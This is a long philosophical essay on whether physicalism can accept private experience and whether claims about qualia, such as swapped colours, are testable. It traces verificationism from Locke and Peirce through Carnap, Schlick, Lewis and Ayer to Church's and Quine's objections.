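# Whether physicalism can accept private experience, and whether hypotheses about qualia can be tested

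## Private experience, physicalism and the demand for a test

In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke described two men whose sense organs differ. A violet's colour looks to one man the way a marigold's looks to the other, and vice versa. Both men learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they use the words alike, and they can tell the flowers apart equally well. Locke thought that neither man could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot enter the other's body and see through his eyes.

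Locke raised the case only to argue that neither man's idea of blue would be false, because it would distinguish violets from other things equally well in both. He thought that people's colour appearances are in fact nearly always alike, but declined to give his reasons, and he considered the opposite supposition of little use even if someone proved it. Some fifteen years earlier, the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, whom Alex Byrne quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, had accepted that nearly everyone sees black and white alike but doubted that many people have exactly the same sensation of red, yellow or blue. Neither philosopher offered a way to find out who was right.

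Several later philosophers argued that there is nothing to settle about whether two people's colour experiences match or are swapped. They held that two hypotheses differ only if some possible observation would favour one over the other (the testability premise), and that no observation would favour swapped colours over matching ones. They reasoned in the same way about the claim that a brain process may be accompanied by an inner feeling over and above the process itself. The argument matters most to physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, because their critics often say that physicalism leaves out private experience.

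### What philosophers mean by qualia

Philosophers use *qualia* (singular *quale*) to mean the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or coffee tastes to someone. Byrne introduces them with patches of vermilion, crimson and turquoise. Seeing the crimson patch is more like seeing the vermilion one than seeing the turquoise one. Qualia are the properties of experiences that account for such similarities and differences. Defined this way, they pose little threat to physicalism, since a physicalist can say that they will turn out to be properties of the brain.

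Other writers include more in the definition of qualia. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) used the word for features of mental states that no amount of physical information includes, which makes qualia a problem for physicalism by definition. In *Quining Qualia*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) listed four features that the tradition ascribes to qualia and argued that nothing has them.

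According to the tradition, the taste of a particular mouthful of coffee is *ineffable*, because no speaker, however eloquent, can tell a listener exactly how the coffee tastes at that moment. The taste is also *intrinsic*, meaning that it does not depend on its relations to anything else. Many also think it is simple, with no parts to describe, which would help to explain why it is ineffable. It is *private*, because any test of the drinker's behaviour or physiology would miss the taste itself, so nobody can compare one drinker's taste with another's. Finally, the drinker knows the taste *directly*, without inferring it from anything else.

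Most of the dispute about testing concerns privacy and direct knowledge. If tastes are private, other people cannot test for them. If the drinker also knows them directly, one person can observe what nobody else can, so it matters whether that person's observation counts as a test.

### Physicalism and its rivals

The main positions on mind and body are easiest to compare using a single example. Someone hits their thumb with a hammer. Nerves fire, the brain responds, the thumb hurts, and the person yells.

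The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) opens with a slogan that defines physicalism as the thesis that everything is physical. Physicalists accept that an injured thumb hurts, but they hold that the pain is itself physical, or at least that the physical facts fix it. Philosophers state the weaker claim in terms of *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. If pain supervenes on the physical, two people who match in every physical respect, including their surroundings, cannot differ in how their thumbs feel.

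The identity theory is a more specific form of physicalism. It holds that pain is a process in the brain, not merely something that accompanies one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, J. J. C. Smart, an early defender of the theory, explains how this can be true even though "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning. Lightning is an electric discharge, although those two terms also differ in meaning and people who could see lightning needed theory and experiment to learn what it was.

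Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might play this role. In a Martian made of silicon, a quite different state could play it, and on this view the Martian would also be in pain. The identity theory seems to rule that out, at least if it ties pain to one kind of neural process.

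Dualists hold that the mental and the physical are radically different kinds of thing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind*, most people who believe in a non-physical mind also believe that mind and body act on each other, as when a blow causes pain and the pain causes a yell.

Epiphenomenalism is a form of dualism in which brain events cause both the pain and the yell, but the pain causes nothing. William Robinson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, cites T. H. Huxley's 1874 comparison of mental events to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to the work of the locomotive. He also notes that a person who touches a hot stove can pull their hand back before feeling any pain, so pain is not always needed to produce the withdrawal.

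Epiphenomenalism is hard to test. If a non-physical pain moved the muscles, the physical causes of the yell would be incomplete, and a physiologist could in principle look for the gap. An epiphenomenalist expects no gap, and so predicts the same hammer blow, nerve activity and yell as a physicalist.

Swapped colours challenge different theories depending on how much the two people share. If they share only their behaviour, the case refutes behaviourism, the view that there is nothing to the mind beyond behaviour and dispositions to behave. If they share their whole functional organisation, it refutes functionalism. It refutes physicalism only if they are alike in every physical respect and their colours still differ. Physicalism permits the kind of privacy Locke's two men have, because their organs differ in structure and a physicalist can attribute the difference in their colours to that.

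### The argument and its three versions

Suppose Ann and Ben use colour words the same way and sort coloured things alike. The argument against swapped colours has three steps.

1. Two hypotheses are distinct only if some possible observation would favour one over the other.
2. No possible observation would favour the hypothesis that Ann's colours are swapped relative to Ben's over the hypothesis that they match, or the other way about.
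3. So these are not two distinct hypotheses, and someone who suggests that Ann's colours are swapped has not suggested anything that could be true instead of their matching.

The argument's form is valid, but people who assert step 1 have meant at least three things by it, and step 3 follows from only one of them.

On the meaning version, two sentences differ in meaning only if some test could tell them apart. This is verificationism, the doctrine that a statement's meaning lies in how one could test it. The logical positivists held it in the 1920s and 1930s, and Byrne notes that they sometimes used swapped colours as their example of a claim nobody could verify. Step 3 does follow from this version. On this view, "Ann's colours are swapped" is neither true nor false, and a physicalist need not explain how a swap could occur while all the physical facts stayed the same, because nobody has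 managed to describe one.

On the scientific version, an untestable difference lies outside science. Dennett recalls a remark he attributes to Einstein, that science could not give us the taste of the soup. Someone who accepts the remark may still think that the soup has a taste, and that it either tastes the same to two diners or does not. For Ann and Ben, it follows only that we cannot use science to find out whether their experiences are the same. This is much less useful to a physicalist who hoped to be rid of the problem, since physicalism could still be wrong about a fact that no experiment can test.

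On the evidential version, which is weaker again, a difference is untestable if there is no evidence either way. Byrne sets out the matching argument for scepticism about other people's qualia. None of my evidence, including how others behave and use colour words, favours the hypothesis that tomatoes look to them as they look to me over the hypothesis that their reds and greens are reversed. If my evidence does not favour a claim over its rival, I do not know the claim. So I do not know how tomatoes look to other people. The philosopher Ned Block accepts a conclusion of this kind, holding that we do not know whether anyone's colours are swapped.

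This sort of ignorance is possible only if there are two distinct hypotheses, so someone who defends only the evidential version must deny step 3. Neutral evidence also doesn't oblige anyone to treat the two hypotheses as equally likely. Locke thought that nobody could know whether two people's colour experiences matched, but he was still strongly inclined to believe that they did.

The three versions are easy to confuse, because "there is no way to tell" sounds like a reason for all three conclusions. The meaning version has the strongest consequences and needs by far the most defence. The evidential version is the easiest to accept, and it does not rule out private experience.

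### Public tests and first-person tests

Step 2 refers to every possible observation but does not specify who makes them. A public test has a result that any observer could check, such as what Ann says, how she arranges a set of coloured chips, or what a scanner records in her brain. A first-person test is an observation that only the person having the experience can make, such as noticing that the coffee tastes more bitter than it did yesterday.

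Public tests detect some differences in how colours look. Byrne describes a 1968 experiment in which Hurvich and colleagues looked for the wavelength at which light appears green with no trace of blue or yellow. The answers from 50 people, all of whom could pass as having normal colour vision, ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. This is a wide range, since a shift of 15 nanometres from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Step 2 concerns a swap so thorough that no discrepancy of this kind shows up, so these differences are not an example of it.

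First-person tests don't help with Ann and Ben. Ann can observe how tomatoes look to her and Ben how they look to him, but neither can compare the two, as Locke pointed out. So philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s, several of them independently, considered how one person's experiences compare over time. Suppose Ann wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow, while nobody else notices a change. Her observation seems to favour "my colours have swapped since yesterday" over "my colours are as they were". If first-person tests count, step 2 is false of this hypothesis. But Ann's test depends on her memory of yesterday's colours, and Dennett argues that she would be surprised in just the same way if her memory had been tampered with instead.

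Someone might accept Ann's overnight swap and still deny that her colours can be compared with Ben's. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker named this the Frege–Schlick view, after the logician Gottlob Frege and the Vienna philosopher Moritz Schlick. It holds that comparisons of qualia make sense within one person's life but not between people. It applies the testability premise but counts first-person tests. On this view, Ann has qualia and can learn something about how they change, but the question whether they match Ben's has no content.

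Someone who hits their thumb with a hammer observes that the thumb hurts. If that observation counts as evidence, it rules out, for that person, the hypothesis that the brain process occurs without any feeling. It does not show whether the pain is a brain process or a non-physical effect of one, since the identity theorist and the epiphenomalist both expect the thumb to hurt. To decide between these views from the observation, one would have to add that feeling a pain also reveals what sort of thing a pain is.

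Epiphenomenalists have difficulty explaining how a report, such as Ann telling Ben what she notices, could turn a first-person test into a public one. If pain causes nothing, it does not cause anyone to say "I am in terrible pain". Critics conclude that the speaker would say so whether or not there was any pain, which would make the testimony worthless. Robinson replies that one brain event produces both the pain and the report, so the report would not have occurred without the pain. It is disputed whether that is enough for the report to give knowledge of the pain. A physicalist who identifies the pain with the brain event does not face the problem.

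### Places to resist the argument

Someone who wants to keep private experience as a real subject of true and false claims has several places to object.

- One can reject the meaning version of step 1, as Block and Jerry Fodor did in 1972, when they wrote that the standard verificationist objections to the inverted spectrum had not persuaded them.
- One can ask what "possible" covers in step 1. An observation might be possible with today's instruments, with some future instrument, or only for a being that could do what Locke said no mind can do. The more generous the reading, the easier the premise is to accept and the harder step 2 is to establish.
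- One can deny that a swap would stay hidden in behaviour. Human colour experience is lopsided: the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. If Ann's blues and yellows were exchanged and she was otherwise normal, she would judge the most vivid things she calls blue to be lighter than the most vivid things she calls yellow, and Ben would notice.
- One can count bodies as evidence. Ann's eyes and brain are built much like Ben's, and some philosophers take that as a reason to think that her experiences are like his too.
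- One can count testimony. Some philosophers, known as representationalists, hold that to have the quale in question simply is for something to look red to one. Ann can then learn about other people's qualia by being told that tomatoes look red to them.
- One can insist that first-person tests are tests, which saves at least the hypothesis of an overnight swap.
- One can grant all three steps and dispute how far they reach. If there is no fact about whether Ann's red matches Ben's, it does not follow that either of them lacks an experience of red. The supposition of a zombie, a physical duplicate of Ann who feels nothing at all, is a different hypothesis from a swap, and anyone who wants to dismiss it on grounds of testability has to say whether Ann's own observation that she feels something is allowed to count.

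## 1878 to 1936: meaning as a method of testing

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce stated an early form of the testability premise in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878). He thought that people often mistake a difference in wording for a difference in belief. To correct this, he proposed a maxim that we clarify our idea of a thing by considering which effects we take it to have that could conceivably bear on practice. He held that our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. For example, when people call a diamond hard, they mean that many other substances will not scratch it.

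Peirce applied the maxim to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine, denied by most Protestants, that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ while keeping all the properties we can perceive. He argued that by "wine" we can only mean something with certain effects on our senses, so talk of a liquid that has every effect of wine but is really blood is "senseless jargon". If Catholics and Protestants expect the same effects on the senses, in this life and the next, they only imagine that they disagree. The argument about Ann's and Ben's colours has the same form, but concerns experiences instead of wine.

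How much the maxim excludes depends on which effects count. Peirce imagined a diamond that formed inside a cushion of soft cotton and burned up before anything pressed on it. In 1878 he thought that calling it hard or not was only a question of how we arrange our language. By 1905 he held that the diamond really would have resisted a scratch. On the later view, two things can differ even if nobody ever observes the difference, as long as some test would have revealed it.

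The psychologist and philosopher William James popularized the maxim. In *Pragmatism* (1907) he wrote that there can be no difference anywhere that doesn't make a difference elsewhere, meaning a difference in concrete fact and in how somebody acts. He counted more kinds of effects than Peirce did, including the effects of a belief on the believer, so he disagreed with Peirce about the Mass. He said that the change of substance has tremendous consequences for communicants who believe that they are feeding on the substance of God, although only people who already believe in the change will take this idea seriously.

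James came closer to qualia in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), where he imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a soulless body that talks, blushes and nurses the sick exactly as a living woman would. He had earlier suggested that two hypotheses with the same future consequences mean the same thing, and he now saw a flaw in this. He thought nobody would accept the automaton as a full equivalent, because people want the love behind the behaviour, not only the behaviour. The difference therefore matters to the lover, but wanting a real sweetheart gives the lover no way to test whether they have one.

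### Carnap on other people's feelings

The Vienna Circle turned the pragmatists' maxim, or something very like it, into a general criterion of meaning. Schlick formed the group in 1924, and its members included the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the Austrian sociologist Otto Neurath. Carnap's *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928) required every meaningful statement to have "factual content". A statement has factual content if one can at least conceive of and describe an experience that would support the statement or its negation.

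This requirement is liberal. Carnap allowed "there is a certain red colour whose sight causes terror" because anyone can describe seeing a red and being terrified by it, even though he knew of no way to find such a red. He excluded "Jupiter sits in this cloud" when the speaker adds that neither the look of the cloud nor any other perception would show that Jupiter is there. He put that sentence in the same class as "this triangle is virtuous".

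Carnap then imagined a realist and an idealist, both geographers, who travel to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists. They agree that it does, and they agree on its position, shape and height. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain is also real and the idealist replies that only their perceptions are. Neither proposes an experiment to settle the matter, and Carnap concluded that neither had made a statement.

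Carnap treated the question of whether other people have consciousness in the same way. He argued that we can recognise that a person, A, is joyful only from something physical, such as A's expression, gestures or words. So "A is joyful" can be translated into a statement about those signs, or into a prediction of how A will react under certain conditions. To the objection that "A is joyful" means more than this, Carnap replied that the sentence does express more, but only an image in the speaker's mind. The speaker pictures a feeling of joy, which can only be the speaker's own kind, since the speaker knows no other. People often picture more than they say, as when someone says that a bench is small and happens to picture it as green. A bench can be green, so that picture could be turned into a further statement about it, but Carnap thought that no conceivable fact could link the pictured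 joy to A's behaviour.

Carnap's definition doesn't obviously support this. It requires only a conceivable experience that would support the statement, and A's own joy seems to be one. Carnap gets his result by counting only the experiences of the person judging A, but the definition doesn't include that restriction.

He made that restriction explicit four years later in *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932), where he argued that every sentence of psychology can be translated into a sentence about physical events. He wrote that people test a claim by deducing from it sentences that belong in their own record of observations and then checking the record, and that a claim has no content if no such sentences follow from it.

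Carnap compared two claims, "This wooden support is very firm" and "Mr. A is now excited". An observer infers the firmness from the support's shape and colour, and A's excitement from his face or his handwriting. Either inference can be wrong. For Carnap, to call the support firm is to say that its physical structure keeps it from bending noticeably under a light load. To call A excited is to say that his body, and especially his nervous system, is in a state marked by rapid pulse and breathing, and that certain stimuli will make him give vehement and factually unsatisfactory answers or move in an agitated way. Physicists would laugh at someone who said that the support also contained a hidden firmness that accompanied its structure and showed itself through it. Carnap thought most psychologists of his day held the same view of excitement.

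Carnap answered several objections, including the argument from analogy. According to this argument, when I am angry I behave in a certain way and also feel something, so other people who behave that way probably feel something too. Carnap accepted analogies in general. If one box contains matches, a similar box probably does too. But I can open the second box to check, while on his opponent's account there is no way to check what another person feels. Carnap also thought that the words "I am angry" were misleading, and that the experience itself would be better reported as "now anger", which contains no "I" to replace with somebody else's name.

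Carnap replied that if I ask A, I have to understand A's answer before I can decide whether to believe it, and that I understand it only if I can test it. A meaningless sentence doesn't gain a meaning because A says it, just as it wouldn't if bright patterns in the sky happened to spell it out. I can in principle check what A tells me about the geography of China, but I can't check what he tells me about his anger unless I may take it as a report on his body. Taken that way, it is useful evidence that differs from a barometer reading at most in degree. Carnap therefore said that a claim about another person's feeling must be testable through the body, because only the person's body ever enters my record.

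It's a good reason to think that A's body supplies all my evidence. To conclude that I am talking only about A's body, Carnap also needs the premise that a sentence means no more than the speaker can test, which his opponents deny. He may also have been less opposed to private experience than his slogans suggest. Gergely Ambrus, in a chapter of Damböck, Friedl and Höfer's *Ways of the Scientific World-Conception* (2024), argues that Carnap never rejected the possibility of a private language in which people describe their own experiences to themselves, only its use as a language for science. That would bring him closer to the scientific version of the premise than to the meaning version.

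In 1931 Neurath went further and argued that even someone working alone, who makes a prediction one day and checks it the next, needs clocks and rulers, because the forecaster and the checker are, so to speak, two people. Ambrus reads this as anticipating Wittgenstein's later argument against a private language.

Carnap kept one kind of privacy. In a 1932 paper that Ambrus quotes, he took "only S is immediately aware of S's hunger" to mean that only S can state "S is hungry" as a direct result of the hunger, with no causal chain running outside S's body. Other people have to go by what S does or says. A physicalist can accept all of this, since it concerns physical connections between the nerves and the mouth.

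### Schrödinger and Carnap on whether other minds are testable

In 1935 and 1936 Carnap and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger debated whether science can test the hypothesis that other people have perceptions and thoughts, as one does oneself. Bitbol's (2004) account of the debate, *The problem of other minds*, presents this hypothesis as necessary for doing science. Schrödinger held that it could not be tested scientifically and so lay outside science, while Carnap held that it could be tested empirically like any other.

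Carnap and Schrödinger need not have disagreed about any observation. If Carnap's translations are right, a doctor who finds that a patient is hungry, excited or seeing red confirms an instance of the hypothesis, and many such instances confirm it very well. Schrödinger's argument makes sense only if the hypothesis includes something beyond all such findings. Carnap agreed that nobody could test for this remainder, and concluded that talk of it was meaningless. Schrödinger held that science depends on an assumption it cannot check. He accepted the scientific version of the testability premise but not the meaning version.

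Bitbol thinks both men conceded too much. In his view, scientists begin by taking part in a practice of communication, which presupposes that any two members could change places, rather than by supposing that their colleagues have minds. They talk about other people's perceptions later, as a way of expressing confidence in the practice. This may well be how science works, and it would explain why nobody waits for a proof of other minds before reading a colleague's measurements. But it does not answer whether the colleague feels anything.

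### Schlick on two people's greens

Carnap wrote mostly about anger, joy and excitement, which people show in characteristic ways. Colour experience is harder to treat his way, because a thorough swap of colour experiences would leave everyone's behaviour unchanged. Schlick discussed this case in *Positivism and Realism* (1932).

Schlick first looks at two pieces of green paper and sees that they are the same colour. He has both experiences at once, and they verify the statement. Then he shows one of the papers to somebody else and asks whether this person sees the green as he does. The other observer also calls it green, and agrees that it is yellower than the carpet, bluer than the billiard cloth and darker than a certain plant. As with Locke's two men, none of this shows that the experiences match. The other observer's experience might even be like Schlick's experience of a musical tone.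 The two would never disagree, provided that each one's experiences were arranged in the same order.

Schlick observed that many philosophers admitted this but said that the experiences were "highly probably" alike, which was roughly Locke's position. He thought they had not identified anything that could be probable. In his view, we can verify that two people have the same experience only by checking that their words and other reactions agree, so this agreement is all that the statement means. Schlick wrote that the further claim that the experiences are alike in quality is meaningless rather than false.

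Schlick supported this with Einstein's treatment of time. Physicists had assumed that because they knew what it meant for two events in one place to happen at the same moment, they also knew what it meant for distant events. Einstein pointed out that the distant case needs its own definition, and gave one by describing a method of measurement. Schlick argued that "the same colour" likewise has a plain meaning within one person's experience but needs a new definition when applied to two people. People go wrong by assuming that the old meaning carries over.

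Schlick argued that surgically joining the two observers' nervous systems would not settle the matter. Anyone who compared the two greens through such a connection would be comparing two experiences in one consciousness, and the question was about experiences in different ones. He concluded that verification was logically impossible, not merely beyond present technique. Anyone could still believe in a further meaning, but only in "utter silence", since nothing they said or did could depend on it.

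### Lewis's robot and Schlick's reply

The American pragmatist C. I. Lewis sympathised with much of this and endorsed the demand that concepts answer to experience. But Lewis (1934), in *Experience and Meaning*, distinguished two senses of "verifiable". Calling a claim verifiable can mean that we would recognise certain experiences as verifying it if we had them, or that we can get to those experiences from where we stand. He held that a claim needs to be verifiable only in the first sense to be meaningful.

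Lewis applied this to toothache. A robot could have a swollen jaw and behave exactly like a sufferer without being in any pain. If we ask whether another person is like the robot, we are asking whether any pain goes with the behaviour. The positivist says this question is meaningless unless it is about the behaviour, which Lewis thought begged the question.

He compared the other person's toothache with one that he himself might have tomorrow. He can't verify tomorrow's pain today, because today he has only a fear of it. He still knows what he is afraid of, because he can imagine it. He can imagine the other person's pain just as well, so he knows what would make it true that the other person is not an automaton. He admitted that he could verify his own pain when tomorrow came but could never verify the other person's, since any experience he had would be his own. He concluded that a supposition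 can have meaning even where verification is altogether impossible.

Schlick (1936), in *Meaning and Verification*, replied that the disagreement was smaller than Lewis supposed. The criterion requires that a statement be verifiable, not that anyone has verified it. "Waiting" is a legitimate method of verification, so a statement about tomorrow's toothache meets the criterion. Schlick even counted as verifiable the hypothesis that people survive their own deaths, which Lewis had said that science could hardly verify. The prescription for verifying it is "Wait until you die!" Schlick saw no reason to exclude this first-person test, although he thought that one could also describe public evidence for survival.

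The essay is mainly about what "possible" means in "possible to verify". Schlick called something empirically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature. We learn what is possible in this sense from experience, with varying degrees of certainty. He was sure he could lift a book, thought he could lift a table, doubted he could lift a billiard table, and knew he could not lift a car. If meaning depended on this kind of possibility, sentences would be more or less meaningful, and our judgment of how meaningful they were would change with our knowledge of physics.

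Schlick argued that meaning requires only the logical possibility of verification. Something is logically possible if one can describe it without breaking the rules for using one's words. "Rivers flow uphill" is meaningful even though nature forbids what it describes, whereas "The lady wore a dark red dress which was bright green" describes nothing, because nobody has provided a use for that combination of words. When verification is logically impossible, it is because the speaker has laid down no rule for it, and the speaker can fix this by laying one down. Schlick concluded that no genuine question is unanswerable in principle. He summed up his view by saying that the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification, and empiricists spent the following decades trying and failing to turn this into a workable criterion.

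This was the background to his treatment of private pain, which he tied to five sentences. One more piece of vocabulary is needed. Schlick used "M" for the body that people normally call "my body". It is the one whose back and eyes I never see without a mirror, and the one whose sense organs affect everything I perceive. The sentences are these:

- P: "I feel pain only when the body M is hurt."
- Q: "I can feel only my pain."
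- R: "I can feel somebody else's pain as well as my own."
- S: "I can feel pain in other bodies as well as in my own."
- T: "I can feel *only my* pain", which has the same words as Q but is said by a solipsist, someone who thinks that nothing beyond their own experience can be known or meant.

If Q is just another way of saying P, so that "my pain" means pain that depends on the body M, then Q is true but might have been false. Schlick asks us to imagine that he feels pain whenever his friend's body is injured, feels tired after his friend has taken a long walk, and sees nothing when his friend's eyes are closed. This may be physically impossible, but the description breaks no rules of language. If it happened, Q would be false and R would be true. On this reading, the privacy of pain is an ordinary fact about which bodies affect which experiences.

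Faced with the same events, the solipsist can avoid the refutation of Q by refusing to say "I feel my friend's pain" and saying "My pain is in my friend's body" instead, which is to prefer S to R. Schlick accepts this as a way of talking, since R and S describe the same events in different languages. But the solipsist has now decided to call every felt pain "mine", whatever happens and whichever body it depends on. Under that rule "I feel my pain" means no more than "I feel pain", and T becomes a tautology. It expresses the solipsist's rule for using the word "my", not a discovery about the limits of experience. Schlick compared the phrase "white horse", which is informative only because a horse might have been another colour, just as "my pain" is informative only if the pain could have been someone else's.

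Schlick credited Wittgenstein with the imagined cases, although Ambrus points out that Wittgenstein had argued between 1929 and 1932 that "I feel your pain" is nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, Schlick judged solipsism to be a contingent truth that its defenders treat as unfalsifiable.

If Schlick is right, the sentence "nobody else can feel my pain" gives little reason to doubt physicalism. Taken as P, it describes how human bodies happen to be separated, which physiology can explain, and taken as T, it doesn't describe anything that physiology could leave out.

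The argument does, however, undermine what Schlick had said about colours. In 1932 he dismissed the test of joining two nervous systems because whoever made the comparison would be comparing experiences in a single consciousness. That objection relies on the solipsist's rule that whatever I experience is mine, whichever body it comes from. By the standards of 1936 he could have adopted the other language, in which "the green that O sees" means the colour that appears when O's eyes are open and M's are shut. Seeing the paper as red through O's eyes and green through M's would then be a describable observation in favour of swapped colours, so the hypothesis would have a meaning.

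Schlick also did not discuss Lewis's robot, which remains a problem for him. If we test "O has toothache" by whether pain occurs when O's jaw swells, everybody but Lewis counts as a robot, because P is true and Lewis feels nothing on these occasions. If we test it by O's behaviour, a robot that groans convincingly has toothache, which was Lewis's complaint. Schlick's best option is probably to say that O has toothache if Lewis would feel pain were he connected to O's body as he is to his own. But such a connection might merely cause a new pain in Lewis rather than let him feel one that O already had. Even if it did let him feel O's pain, "O has toothache" would now mean more than O's behaviour shows, which Carnap, and Schlick himself in 1932, had said was impossible.

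## 1936 to 1965: why the verification criterion failed, and what survived it

Schlick equated a statement's meaning with the method of its verification, but he didn't say exactly how a statement must be connected to observations to count as verifiable. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer tried to in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), which brought the Vienna Circle's doctrines to English readers. He had attended the Circle's meetings in early 1933 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, was only 24 when he wrote the book. To support the argument against swapped colours, his criterion had to exclude "your colours are swapped relative to mine" as meaningless while keeping everything scientists want to say.

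### Ayer's criterion of 1936

In the book's first chapter, *The Elimination Of Metaphysics*, Ayer rejected two strict rules. One was that a sentence is meaningful only if observations could prove it true. This rule would make scientific laws meaningless, because a law such as "arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of cases, and no finite number of observations can prove it. Schlick had accepted this result and treated laws as an important kind of nonsense, which Ayer thought was a hedge.

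The other rule was that observations must be able to prove a sentence false. Ayer objected that a failed prediction refutes a hypothesis only if the circumstances were as the experimenter took them to be, and it is always logically possible that they were not. The lecture notes *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) add a simpler objection. No finite number of observations could prove "there is at least one red swan" false, yet the sentence is plainly meaningful.

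Ayer settled for a weaker criterion. Under it, a sentence is meaningful if we can deduce from it, together with other premises, an observation statement that we can't deduce from those premises alone. An observation statement is one that records an actual or possible observation. "Arsenic makes rats ill" passes because, together with "this rat has eaten arsenic", it implies that this rat will be ill, which doesn't follow from the second premise alone.

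The trouble is that Ayer put no restriction on the other premises. Consider this deduction:

1. Your colours are swapped relative to mine.
2. If your colours are swapped relative to mine, then this tomato is red.
3. So this tomato is red.

Line 3 is an observation statement. It follows from lines 1 and 2 together but not from line 2 alone, so line 1 is meaningful by Ayer's criterion, even though nobody has any reason to believe line 2. The same argument works with any other sentence in place of line 1, including "The Absolute is lazy", the kind of metaphysics Ayer wanted to exclude. According to the notes, this objection comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

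### The 1946 repair and Church's proof

Ayer accepted that his criterion was too generous, and in the second edition of the book he restricted the extra premises. *What Hempel didn't say about Ayer and Church* (2009) quotes the new version, which has two parts:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone.
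- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with certain other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of the other premises must be analytic (true by virtue of meaning), directly verifiable, or something we can independently show to be indirectly verifiable.

A meaningful statement must now be analytic or verifiable in one of these ways. This blocks the tomato argument, because nobody could show that line 2 is verifiable without first showing that the sentence about swapped colours is verifiable.

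The American logician Alonzo Church (1949) showed in a two-page review that the repair fails too. His construction needs three observation statements, none of which entails another. Let K be "the kettle is boiling", W "the window is open" and L "the lamp is on", and let S be "your colours are swapped relative to mine". Now form a compound statement, C:

*Either the kettle is not boiling and the window is open, or the lamp is on and your colours are not swapped relative to mine.* In symbols, this is (¬K ∧ W) ∨ (L ∧ ¬S).

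1. Add K to C. If the kettle is boiling, the first half of C is false, so the second half must be true, and the lamp is on. K does not entail this alone, so C is directly verifiable.
2. Add S to C. If your colours are swapped, the second half of C is false, so the first half must be true, and the window is open. Step 1 showed that C is a permitted premise. So if C does not entail W alone, S is indirectly verifiable.
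3. Suppose instead that C does entail W alone. Then each half of C entails W, so L and ¬S together entail W. But L does not entail W alone. So ¬S, combined with the observation statement L, entails a new observation statement, and ¬S is directly verifiable.

So for any sentence S, either S or its denial passes. Since a sentence is true exactly when its denial is false, it's hard to see how one could be meaningful and the other not. For swapped colours, the first two steps are enough, because a lit lamp and matching colours do not entail an open window.

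The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that conjunctions raise a further difficulty. "This tomato is red and your colours are swapped relative to mine" entails "this tomato is red", so it passes Ayer's revised test. If the conjunction is meaningful, it is true or false. Suppose the tomato is red. If the conjunction is true, your colours are swapped, and if it is false, they are not. Either way the claim about your colours is true or false, and Ayer held that nonsense is neither.

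These proofs show that the sentence about swapped colours passes Ayer's test by a trick that works for every sentence, so passing is no evidence that it has a meaning. But a physicalist can't use the test to dismiss the sentence as nonsense either.

Ayer also had trouble with the experiences of other people. *A Logical Positivist's Progress*, a chapter on his changing views, notes that he later described his 1936 view as identifying other people's experiences with their behaviour, but argues that the theory in his 1936 book was subtler. In 1940 he argued that an experience that is in fact yours could conceivably have been mine, so I can understand the claim that you have it. He withdrew this argument in 1946 because he thought our conventions for using words make it necessary that two people never own the same experience. In his last paper he wrote that he still had no solution that entirely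 satisfied him, but expected to find one by combining the argument from analogy with the idea that other people's experiences best explain what they do. Both approaches treat other people's experiences as something we infer from evidence, a step the verification criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Objections to the principle itself

Perhaps someone will eventually find a formula that avoids Church's proof. Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, points to several later attempts and thinks the common verdict of total failure is too harsh. Even a formula that worked would face other objections.

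The best-known objection applies the principle to itself. "A sentence is meaningful only if it is analytic or verifiable" does not look analytic, and no observation seems to bear on it, so by its own standard it is meaningless. Carnap's answer, as Uebel explains it, was that the principle is a proposal that scientists use a language in which every factual sentence has some connection with possible observations. People adopt or reject a proposal for its usefulness, rather than assert it as true or false.

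I think this answer works, but it makes the principle much less useful against private experience. Someone who declines Carnap's proposal and keeps talking about swapped colours has not made a mistake. Carnap could say that a language without such talk is clearer and serves science better, but he could not say that swapped colours are impossible.

A second objection is that we have to understand a sentence before we can know what would verify it, so its meaning cannot be the method of its verification. Uebel thinks this objection does not apply to Schlick's view. Schlick agreed that nobody can start verifying a sentence without understanding it, but he held that understanding it *consists in* knowing what would verify it. This is compatible with having to learn what would verify it before starting to verify it.

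The American philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1951 that the principle assigns observations to sentences one at a time. We deduce a prediction from a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other laws, and if the prediction fails, we can give up any of them. Ayer had used the same point in 1936 to argue that hypotheses can't be conclusively refuted, but Quine concluded that a single sentence doesn't generally have its own set of confirming and refuting observations. He did not reject verificationism altogether, and Uebel notes that he was happy to accept the label "verification theory of meaning" for his own view.

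Quine's point makes the second step of the argument against swapped colours harder to establish. The hypothesis that Ann's colours are swapped relative to Ben's predicts nothing by itself. Combined with the assumption that people with similar visual systems have similar colour experiences, it predicts that a physiologist will find a difference between Ann's and Ben's visual systems. So whether an observation could favour the swap depends on which assumptions we may add. Someone who thinks that two physically identical people could have different colour experiences will reject that assumption, and the dispute shifts to whether we have any reason to accept it.

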